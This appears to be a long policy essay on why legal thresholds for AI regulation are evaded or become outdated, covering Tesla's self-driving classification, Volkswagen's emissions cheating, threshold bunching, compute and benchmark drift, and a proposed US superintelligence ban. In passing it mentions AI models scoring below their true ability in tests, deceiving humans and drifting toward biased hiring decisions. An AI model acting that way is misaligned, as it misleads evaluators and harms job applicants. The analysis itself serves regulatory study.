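California defined autonomous technology by whether it was capable of driving a car without anyone actively controlling or monitoring it. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that the state's testing rules require a driver in the seat. If a driver's presence took a car outside the definition, those rules would cover no cars at all. He argues that a car under development needs the driver because it may be able to drive itself but not yet safely.

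Tesla's case is harder. In late 2020, while testing a feature called Full Self-Driving with a small group of customers, Tesla told the DMV that the feature did not make cars autonomous. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes Tesla's letters, which list things the software could not recognise or respond to, such as emergency vehicles and construction zones. Tesla said that even the final release would remain at SAE level 2, where the driver must monitor the road. In a longer extract published by Electrek, Tesla explained that it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT" (dynamic driving task) to the system.

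Smith agrees that the feature was functionally level 2, since it needed an attentive driver. But he distinguishes this from its "aspirational level", what the developer hopes the system will eventually do. Tesla called the feature "full self-driving", described the release as a beta and asked selected customers to supervise it closely. In his view, Tesla was testing an automated driving system and should have followed the testing rules. He also cites a later edition of SAE's standard, under which it is incorrect to classify a feature as driver assistance just because road tests require supervision.

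The DMV's eventual case was about Tesla's advertising. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" was a misleading name for features that could not drive the car on their own. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and so avoided both suspensions. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

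Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the decision. It argues that every buyer and user saw "clear and repeated statements" that the car could not drive itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

The DMV objected to how Tesla marketed its cars but agreed with how Tesla classified them, since the agency said they could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla complied with the decision by changing its marketing language, and the cars stayed at level 2.

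The maker of an AI agent could easily tell a regulator that its product is an assistant while advertising it to customers as a replacement for staff. A law could treat the advertisement as evidence of how the company expects people to use the product, and require the company to rebut it. Some honest companies would then have to tone down their marketing, since sellers of quite limited software also call it an "AI employee".

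### Volkswagen and tests on the road

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and it switched the emission controls fully on only when these signals matched a laboratory test. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

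Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU's laboratory test at the time used a fixed pattern of speeds that lasted about 20 minutes, so a manufacturer could improve its results without illegal software by designing an engine to run cleanly at those speeds.

The EU had started work on a road test before the scandal, and applied it to new types of car from September 2017. Testers drive the car in town, in the country and on motorways, with instruments attached to the exhaust. Traffic and weather affect the results, so the EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which raised the limit for a diesel car from 80 to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The tolerance protected honest manufacturers from failing because of a cold day or an imprecise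 instrument, but it also allowed cars to pass while emitting twice the laboratory limit.

Volkswagen's case applies to AI only by analogy. An AI model may also score below its true ability in a test, so a regulator shouldn't rely on a low score alone. But inspectors can measure nitrogen oxides with the same kind of instrument in the laboratory and on the road. AI regulators have no such instrument for autonomy, so they would have to compare test results with records of what customers' agents have done. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, though it might only mean that customers used a better scaffold than the testers.

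### Stopping at 49 employees

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. In the period that economists have studied most closely, one of them required companies to set up a works council. *Why France Has So Many 49-Employee Companies*, a 2012 Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Economists call this kind of clustering near a threshold "bunching".

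*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of the rules from data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. It finds them equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP given how rigid French wages were, but would have been 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on an economic model, while the cluster at 49 employees is visible in a simple count of companies. However, a count can't show how many companies really stopped hiring and how many just reported 49 employees.

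Developers could bunch below a compute threshold in the same way. A developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, would lose very little, because a model trained with 2 per cent more compute would be almost identical. The developer could then improve its model with better data or a better scaffold without using more training compute, whereas a French company that wants to do more work usually needs more people.

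Bunching would also be harder to detect in AI. France has thousands of companies with about 50 employees, so a gap at 50 stands out. If only a dozen developers in the world trained models near a threshold, three totals just below it could be a coincidence. A regulator would learn more by asking those three developers why they stopped there. It could require every developer above half the threshold to report its total and explain any late change of plan, although that would add paperwork for companies the law doesn't otherwise restrict.

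### Splitting one system into several

A law might cover any agent that works for more than four hours without a person's approval. A company could run its agent for three hours and 50 minutes, save its notes and start a new copy that reads them. Six such runs would total 23 hours, and none would exceed the limit. To avoid a test of generality, the company could sell separate agents for bookkeeping, contracts, recruitment and purchasing, with a small program that passes work between them.

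The best-developed rules against splitting come from other fields. EU merger law treats two or more transactions between the same parties within two years as a single transaction, so a buyer can't escape review by acquiring a company in pieces. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who breaks up a deposit to avoid the report commits an offence even if the money was legally obtained. The merger rule is easier to enforce because officials need only dates and names, while the cash rule also requires them to prove that the customer meant to avoid the report.

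An equivalent rule for AI could count agents as one system if one agent's output can start another's action without a person deciding that it should. The six runs would then count as one long run, and the business agents as one broad system. If an employee read the notes each time and decided whether to continue, the runs would stay separate. That seems right, because splitting the work would have put a person back in charge. Aguirre's method of counting compute already does something similar. If a model supplied data to a new model, the compute used to train the first is added to the new model's total.

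Aggregation would be expensive even for companies that are not trying to avoid the threshold. A company with 20 agents would have to check 190 possible pairs to know which agents can pass work to each other. A hospital might buy a scheduling agent and a billing agent from different vendors, connect them through a shared calendar, and unintentionally create a general system. Limiting the rule to connections through which an agent can take consequential actions would exclude many harmless connections.

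The hospital example also raises the question of who is responsible. One vendor may sell a model, another a scaffold and a third the connection to a bank account, and none of them sells an autonomous agent. A law could place the duties on whoever puts the parts together. The EU AI Act similarly transfers a provider's duties to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose.

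Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it without taking on those duties. A scaffold needs no training, so it would never count towards this limit, however much autonomy it added. A duty on those who assemble agents would therefore have to begin when they connect tools or remove an approval step. This duty would cover some very small businesses, such as a bakery that links a chatbot to its ordering system, unless the law exempted agents with low spending limits and easily reversible actions.

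### Countermeasures and their costs

| Route | Countermeasure | Cost to honest firms |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Judge substance over form | Less certainty about which products the law covers |
| Nominal reviewer | Unannounced tests of supervision | Interruptions, and a safe copy of the system for testing |
| Splitting | Aggregate linked systems; place duties on the assembler | Records of connections; new duties for small customers |
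| Staying just below | Reports from firms near the limit | Paperwork for firms below it |
| Tuning to the test | Testing in use | Access to customers' records; tolerance for variable results |
| Moving elsewhere | Apply the law wherever people use the system | Several sets of rules to follow |

Judging substance over form means judging an arrangement by what it does, whatever its owner calls it. The EU's highest court took this approach in the SCHUFA case, treating a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it heavily. British tax law goes further with a general anti-abuse rule, which lets officials cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably consider reasonable. Officials must first ask an independent panel for its opinion, which gives taxpayers some protection against overreach.

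A regulator could ask whether a company would have chosen the same arrangement without the threshold. A retailer that has its staff approve large refunds to prevent fraud would pass. A retailer that added a reviewer the week before the law took effect, and gave that person 3,000 requests a day, would fail. But an honest company might also hire its first reviewer that week because the law required one, so the regulator would have to check whether the reviewer could do the job, using the tests of real supervision already described.

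Those tests work best when a company doesn't know they are coming. If its reviewers approve requests without reading them on 60 per cent of days, five random visits have about a 1 per cent chance of missing all of those days (0.4⁵). If they do so on only 10 per cent of days, the chance rises to 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Surprise visits are therefore much better at finding routine neglect than occasional lapses. After the state audit, New York City's enforcement agency agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, but a company could prepare for a demonstration if it were scheduled in advance.

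Companies that move abroad to avoid a law are hardest to stop when the law regulates development itself. The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer that wants European customers gains little by moving its office. This wouldn't help against a developer that trained a dangerous model in another country and never offered it in Europe. New York City has a milder version of the problem because it can regulate employers in the city but not the vendors elsewhere that build most of their hiring tools. Applying a law to every system in use also burdens honest foreign companies, and small ones may withdraw from the market.

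To deter companies from using any of these routes, the penalty for misclassification has to be larger than the saving divided by the chance of detection. Suppose an employer saves $50,000 a year by wrongly deciding that New York's law doesn't apply to it. If the city detects one violation in 17, roughly the ratio in the state audit, the fine would have to exceed $850,000. Wright and colleagues calculate that the theoretical maximum fine for a year is $547,500, so this employer would save money by taking the risk. Raising the chance of detection to one in five would reduce the necessary fine to $250,000.

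High fines are also hard on companies that make honest mistakes, which would be common under a vague definition. Cihon's three researchers often disagreed about what an agent could do, even though they had the same source code and no reason to favour any answer. A fairer law would fine companies for concealing facts or for classifications that no reasonable assessor could reach, and require only a correction in other cases. It could also let a company ask the regulator for a binding decision before launch. The company would be safe from a fine if it had described its product accurately, but it might wait months for an answer while less careful competitors went ahead.

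## How thresholds go out of date

A threshold can stop working even when every company follows it honestly. Developers may learn to build the same capability with less compute, so that models with that capability fall below the cutoff. Models may reach the maximum score on a test, or the evaluator may revise the test. A system may change after a regulator has approved it. Legal terms can also shift in meaning, as "most advanced" does whenever a better model comes out. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, lowering a compute limit won't help with an agent whose memory has changed its behaviour.

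### The falling cost of a given capability

Suppose legislators choose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP because a dangerous model currently takes about that much compute to train. Better algorithms and data reduce the requirement each year, so after two years a developer could build an equally dangerous model that the limit doesn't cover. Training it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁵ / 3²) if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁵ / 6²) if it falls sixfold.

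Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of the evidence, gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be sixtyfold, based on how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen across all models.

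| Yearly fall | Basis | Compute equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | Lower end of the three collected estimates | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| 60× | MIRI's estimate | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

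The estimates vary so much partly because companies often don't disclose their training compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure the effect of extra compute in only three families of Meta's Llama models. The estimated yearly fall is fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, depending on which family is used. MIRI's measure is arguably the most relevant to a law about danger, since the most efficient developer could be the first to build a dangerous model below the limit. But Epoch AI warns that such estimates rely on trend lines fitted to a handful of models.

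The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. In one of its comparisons, quoted by Epoch AI, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for much larger models, a regulator who divided the limit by six every year would eventually set it too low. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to current models requires a very long extrapolation.

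*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model can become more capable without further training by doing more computation when it answers. Lowering a training-compute threshold would not catch that improvement.

Lowering the limit also becomes less practical over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and perhaps one day on a single consumer graphics chip. A limit low enough to cover such models would be nearly impossible to enforce.

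### The growing number of large models

The compute needed for a given capability is falling, but the largest training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025. They forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁷ FLOP, the level of Aguirre's cap, their median forecast is two models by the end of 2026 and 27 by the end of 2028. These forecasts extrapolate from data for 2017 to 2023 and assume that regulation doesn't discourage anyone from training large models, although Aguirre's cap is meant to discourage it.

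A fixed limit can become too lax and too strict at the same time, because it misses small models that are as capable as the old large ones and covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Whether a regulator should lower or raise the limit depends on its purpose.

A compute threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so it has to rise as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that kept pace would rise from 10²⁵ to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold tied to a fixed level of danger would fall to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the same period, about 700 times lower than the one that kept pace. A regulator has no basis for choosing between them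 unless the legislature has stated what the threshold is for.

### Tests that models outgrow

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test can stop being useful as a threshold. Within about six months of its release, it went from almost impossible for the leading models to almost solved, at least in OpenAI's harness. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The EU AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, so a benchmark that legislators wrote into a first draft could be useless by the time the law applied.

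Ho and colleagues use a simple formula that helps explain saturation. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. Take α as 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one extra unit of capability raises that to 73 per cent. A model three units above the difficulty already scores 95 per cent, and another unit adds only three points. On a test of 50 questions, that is one or two answers, which could easily be luck.

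Faulty questions also limit the highest score a model can reach. If the answer key is wrong for 8 per cent of the questions, a perfect model would score about 92 per cent, so a legal threshold of 95 per cent would never apply to anything. A new benchmark can also look harder than it is. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks in their data, because few models had yet done well on them. A drafter who relied on such an estimate would expect the threshold to last longer than it does.

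One solution to the problem of saturated tests is to put many benchmarks on a common scale, so that new ones can replace old ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 38 benchmarks and 179 models. A fixed cutoff on such a scale still goes out of date, however. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, while the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. If a law had set a limit at 3.0 when GPT-5 was the leading model, the best models would have passed it in six to nine months at that rate.

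The common scale is also open to challenge. It reduces all abilities to one number, and splitting a benchmark in half roughly doubles its influence even though the questions are the same. Many of the scores come from outside sources that generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. A regulator that accepted companies' self-reported scores would have this problem too, and a company that wanted to stay below the limit could report results from its weakest setup.

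An evaluator may also revise the measure itself. Epoch AI announced in November 2026 that it was switching its capabilities index, which uses this approach, to a different statistical method. Researchers should welcome better estimates, but if a law relied on the index, the change could immediately move a model across a threshold, as METR's revision of its task suite could have done to GPT-5. To prevent this, a law could name a version of the test and require the evaluator to score several old models on any replacement. The regulator could then convert the old cutoff to the new scale before the replacement took effect.

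### Systems that change after approval

An approval reflects a system as it was when assessed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a later modification or a new use can move a system into a different risk tier. EU law deals with modified models and modified systems separately.

For models, the rules depend mainly on who makes the change. The one-third rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission limits the new provider's duties to documenting the modification and the data used for it.

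Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the one-third rule never applies to the original provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), everything that provider does to a model after the main training run starts counts as part of the same model. The provider must keep its documents current and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously. It must also keep counting compute, so if a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and each update adds 4 × 10²³, the third update takes the total past 10²⁵ FLOP.

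The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, as the European Commission intended, but it is a poor test of whether a model has changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so a modification could use more than 30 times the usual amount without reaching the limit. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the behaviour of the two versions directly, through their ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. This would detect small but important changes, though someone would have to test every modified model.

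For systems, the AI Act uses the concept of "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* applies the definition to three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change. Take an agent that screens job applications:

- It chooses among tools that the provider listed and tested. This isn't a modification, because the assessment covered it.
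- The provider retrains it on recruiters' decisions. This may be a substantial modification if the assessment did not anticipate it.
- It keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and gradually starts to favour people from certain employers. Nobody has updated anything, but the agent no longer behaves as it did in the assessment.

The last case is runtime behavioural drift, which European product law handles badly. The European Commission's guide to product rules treats changed software as a new product only if an update alters its functions or performance in an unforeseen way, the risk has changed or increased, and someone makes the changed product available or puts it into service. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that drift involves no update or new release, so it's unclear when these conditions would apply.

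The paper's solution is for the provider to regularly save snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and to compare the agent's behaviour with what the assessors approved. The choice of baseline matters. Suppose the agent's rejection rate for applicants over 50 rises by two percentage points a month, and the company investigates any change of five points or more. Comparing each month with the previous one would never trigger an investigation, but comparing it with the approved version would trigger one in the third month.

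The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such drift. This is a strict reading, particularly since the paper also says adequate methods for evaluating drift in groups of agents don't yet exist. A provider could avoid much of the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each task, but this would make the agent less useful to recruiters who want it to remember their preferences.

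### Words whose meaning moves

Under the Commission's guidelines, "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model can therefore lose high-impact capabilities in the legal sense just because its competitors improve. That is reasonable for a rule about the leading developers, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule about weapons or hacking, since an old model could still do the same damage.

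A measure based on human performance can shift too. METR expresses a model's time horizon in terms of how long tasks take skilled people. If the professionals it timed began using AI to finish a 40-hour task in ten hours, the same task would count as only ten hours for a model that completed it. A law would have to specify that the times come from people working without AI, and evaluators may find it harder each year to recruit professionals who still work that way.

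Legislators can make a definition last longer by describing what a system does instead of naming a technology. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, this is why the AI Act does not define "agent". The Act's broad wording did not go out of date when agents arrived, but it leaves companies to work out how the Act applies to agents.

### What updating costs in predictability

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that the law require regular updates to thresholds. Every method of updating makes it harder for a company to know in advance which rules will apply to it.

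| Remedy | What it addresses | Cost in predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Annual adjustment by an official | Falling compute requirements | The limit may change during a training run |
| Delegated acts | Outdated compute limits and benchmarks | Companies don't know when a change will come |
| Threshold relative to the largest model | The growing number of covered models | A company's status depends on its rivals |
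| Sunset clause | Problems that legislators did not foresee | Nobody knows whether the rule will survive |
| Re-testing after a material change | Changes to approved systems | Any large update could end an approval |
| Reserve of secret tasks | Memorised tests | Companies can't check their results beforehand |

An annual adjustment is fairly predictable if the law limits its size. The law might let an official lower a compute limit by at most a factor of three each year, with six months' notice. It could also apply the limit in force when training began, so that a company would not face new duties halfway through a run. But if the limit needed to fall sixfold each year to stay current, it would be four times too high after two years.

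A delegated act is a measure that the European Commission adopts under powers given to it in a law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours delegated acts because the Commission can use them to change the compute threshold without full approval by the European Parliament, although Parliament and the Council can still object. The Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ figure "when necessary", so it can respond to unexpected developments, but developers have little indication of what the threshold will be next year.

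A threshold set relative to the largest model makes the regulator's workload easier to predict than a company's duties. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with no upward trend. If the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, a company planning a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be covered. It would not be covered if a rival first released a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because the threshold would rise to 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the threshold for three months at a time, which would give companies some notice. Dangerous models would still fall below the threshold as the largest models grew, so this version is unsuitable for a ban based on danger.

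A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a review, but companies may delay compliance hoping the rule will lapse, and a deadlocked legislature could let it lapse by accident. Letting only the numerical threshold expire, with a stricter default taking its place, would be safer because companies would then have a reason to support a timely update.

Re-testing is the only remedy in the table that deals with individual systems. Its cost depends on how the law defines a material change. If the law lists the changes that count, such as a new model, a new tool that can take irreversible actions or the removal of an approval step, a company can see in advance which updates will require a test. A list would miss drift, so the regulator would also need scheduled tests or the comparison with an approved baseline. To avoid frequent tests, a company that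 updates its agent every week might save its changes for one release a quarter, which could delay security fixes unless the law exempted them.

Keeping tasks secret can't stop a test from saturating when models really improve. The regulator would have to keep adding harder tasks and include some old ones in each new set so that scores stay comparable. It could publish a few sample tasks and offer each company one confidential trial run, so that the company has some idea of its result before the official test.

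## Fixed rules or flexible standards

Legislators could avoid having to update a threshold by never setting one. They could ban agents that act "without adequate supervision" and leave a regulator or court to decide what that means when a case comes up. The legal economics paper *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is settled before or after people act. "No agent may pay out more than £500 without a person's approval" is a rule. The ban on acting without adequate supervision is a standard, because a company learns exactly what "adequate" means only when someone judges its case.

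*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can consist of one compute threshold or a hundred pages of permitted tools, and a court applying a standard can weigh two facts or twenty. A critic who finds the compute threshold too crude may therefore want a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

### Who pays to work out the content

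Under a rule, the regulator works out once, for everybody, how much supervision is enough. Under a standard, each company has to predict what a court would decide, and the court has to work out the answer again in each dispute. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the law will apply.

Suppose a regulator spends $2 million on research to write a rule about supervision, and each company then spends $1,000 checking whether it complies. A standard would cost only $100,000 to write, but each company would spend $20,000 on lawyers and tests. The total costs are equal if the law covers 100 companies, and the rule is cheaper if it covers more.

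By this reasoning, frontier models and office agents may need different kinds of law. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. At that rate, a standard would remain cheaper than a rule for more than six years. Thousands of businesses run agents, so a rule for agents would pay for itself almost at once. The case for a rule is weaker if it would go out of date quickly. A regulator that had to repeat its $2 million study every two years would need 100 cases in each two-year period to justify the expense.

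Standards become more like rules as courts apply them. If a court held that a clerk who approves 600 requests a day isn't supervising, other employers would know roughly how the standard applied to them. Rulings about models would be less useful, because by the time a court decided that one model did not exceed human performance, its developer might have released two more.

Rules also make predictable mistakes. A £500 limit stops a harmless refund of £600 and allows a fraudulent one of £400. A court applying a standard could get both cases right, but companies have to act before the court decides. A cautious company might give up a lawful agent, while a bolder one might run a dangerous agent and hope to defend it successfully later.

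### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a fixed rule with a very open standard. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI.

The sponsors' descriptions of the ban changed during September. An early statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders referred to systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which tests for control rather than intelligence. The table compares two later descriptions, one that Sanders and Casar published before the bill was ready and one from the press release that accompanied the bill. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the press release.

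| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "Match or exceed" | "Exceeds" |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Modification | Includes AI that "can easily be modified" to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Second way to qualify | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

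Suppose a system equals people in seven out of ten domains and beats them in the other three. The early summary would cover it, but the later description would not, because the system exceeds people in only three domains. A system that beats people in four domains and fails in the other six might have "a broad range" of superhuman abilities, but it would not beat people in "most" domains. The later wording is narrower and a little easier to apply. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) similarly describes the bill's own definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

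Neither description specifies which humans to compare the system with. A model could outperform the average adult in medicine, law and programming but still do worse than the average doctor, lawyer and programmer. An assessor would also need a list of domains, and as the ten-domain score showed, merging two of them can change whether a model meets a threshold.

The second way to qualify is even harder to test. Nobody can safely test whether a system can disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to infer it from narrower abilities such as hacking and persuasion.

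The pause is much more precise. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as the EU's presumption and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. A developer can estimate a system's total operations before training begins and know whether the pause applies.

The end of the pause is less certain because it depends on when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A department with 40 vacancies among 2,000 posts is 98 per cent staffed, and large government departments usually have some vacancies. A company that wanted to restart would argue that this was enough, and an opponent would argue that the rules weren't yet clear. Drafters could avoid the dispute by ending the pause when the department publishes a specified set of rules.

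After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A flexible standard suits this process fairly well, because the company learns the department's view before it acts.

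The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported in November that it was still in committee. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

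### Whether the ban already covers current models

The bill bans superintelligence and, separately, "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include the abilities to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

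Reason argues that current models already qualify. The sponsors' press release claims that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list. It is debatable whether doubling the speed of research "greatly" accelerates it, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

The wording strongly supports the objection. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, and software has automated small parts of the work for decades. A program that tries hundreds of training settings and keeps the best one arguably automates some AI research. A court might avoid this result by reading "the process" to mean all of research and development, but then Anthropic's 26 per cent would fall far short. The text would have to set the threshold, whether at 1, 50 or 100 per cent.

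The sponsor's press release is weaker evidence, because American courts rely mainly on the text of a law and the release describes models too loosely to show that any particular one meets a legal definition.

Two months before Reason's article, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. This is the closest he came to answering Reason's criticism, but it only answers the charge that the bill bans AI in general, not that it bans today's leading models. The sponsors may well intend to cover those models. In the press release, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI instead of humans. If so, the effect Reason identified is intended, and the remaining problem is how far the bill's wording applies beyond the leading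 laboratories.

The ban on precursors could reach far because it covers possession and funding. Someone who downloaded an open model that can deceive people might possess a banned system. An investor might fund one without having seen a test result.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Many laws on dangerous things, including explosives, work this way, and the sponsors compare the bill's penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But inspectors can identify plutonium with an instrument, and they have no comparable way to identify a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, since researchers disagree about which developments would.

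Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the September bill uses this term only once and does not define it. A shorter bill would depend more on how it defines the term. Its drafters could borrow a measure such as Anthropic's factor of two, but they would have to resolve the disputes about its baseline and cause.

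### Prison and fair notice

Reason reports that the Act's criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison and cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Tom's Guide adds that they would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting outside a company.

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and be clear enough to keep police, prosecutors and juries from applying it however they like. Courts can strike down a law that fails this test as "void for vagueness". They generally tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, because a defendant who misreads the law risks a financial penalty rather than prison.

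The Supreme Court applied the vagueness doctrine to a question of risk in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed much longer sentences on people convicted of illegally possessing a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent crimes. One clause counted as violent any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court struck the clause down but did not object to laws that require a jury to decide whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

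The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence resembles the clause in *Johnson*, because a court would have to estimate the risk of an imagined future instead of judging something the defendant did. The list of six traits makes the bill clearer than that clause, provided the bill covers only systems with at least one of those traits. "Deceive humans" at least describes behaviour that a jury could examine. The compute threshold would almost certainly give fair notice, although the law should state how to count compute.

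There is also a good argument that the ban on superintelligence could survive a vagueness challenge. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to criminal prosecutions under antitrust law, where guilt can depend on whether a company restrained trade unduly. Business people could go to prison for misjudging a matter of degree. A developer with many evaluators is arguably better placed than an ordinary citizen to judge whether its model outperforms people.

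Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind can also help a law survive a court challenge, because it protects people who had no idea they were close to breaking the law. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, substantial risk. Suppose an executive reads an internal report estimating a 40 per cent chance that a new model can automate most of the company's research, and orders the work to continue. A jury could fairly call this reckless if the law defined "automate". Without a definition, the executive could know every fact about the model and still not know whether continuing the work was illegal.

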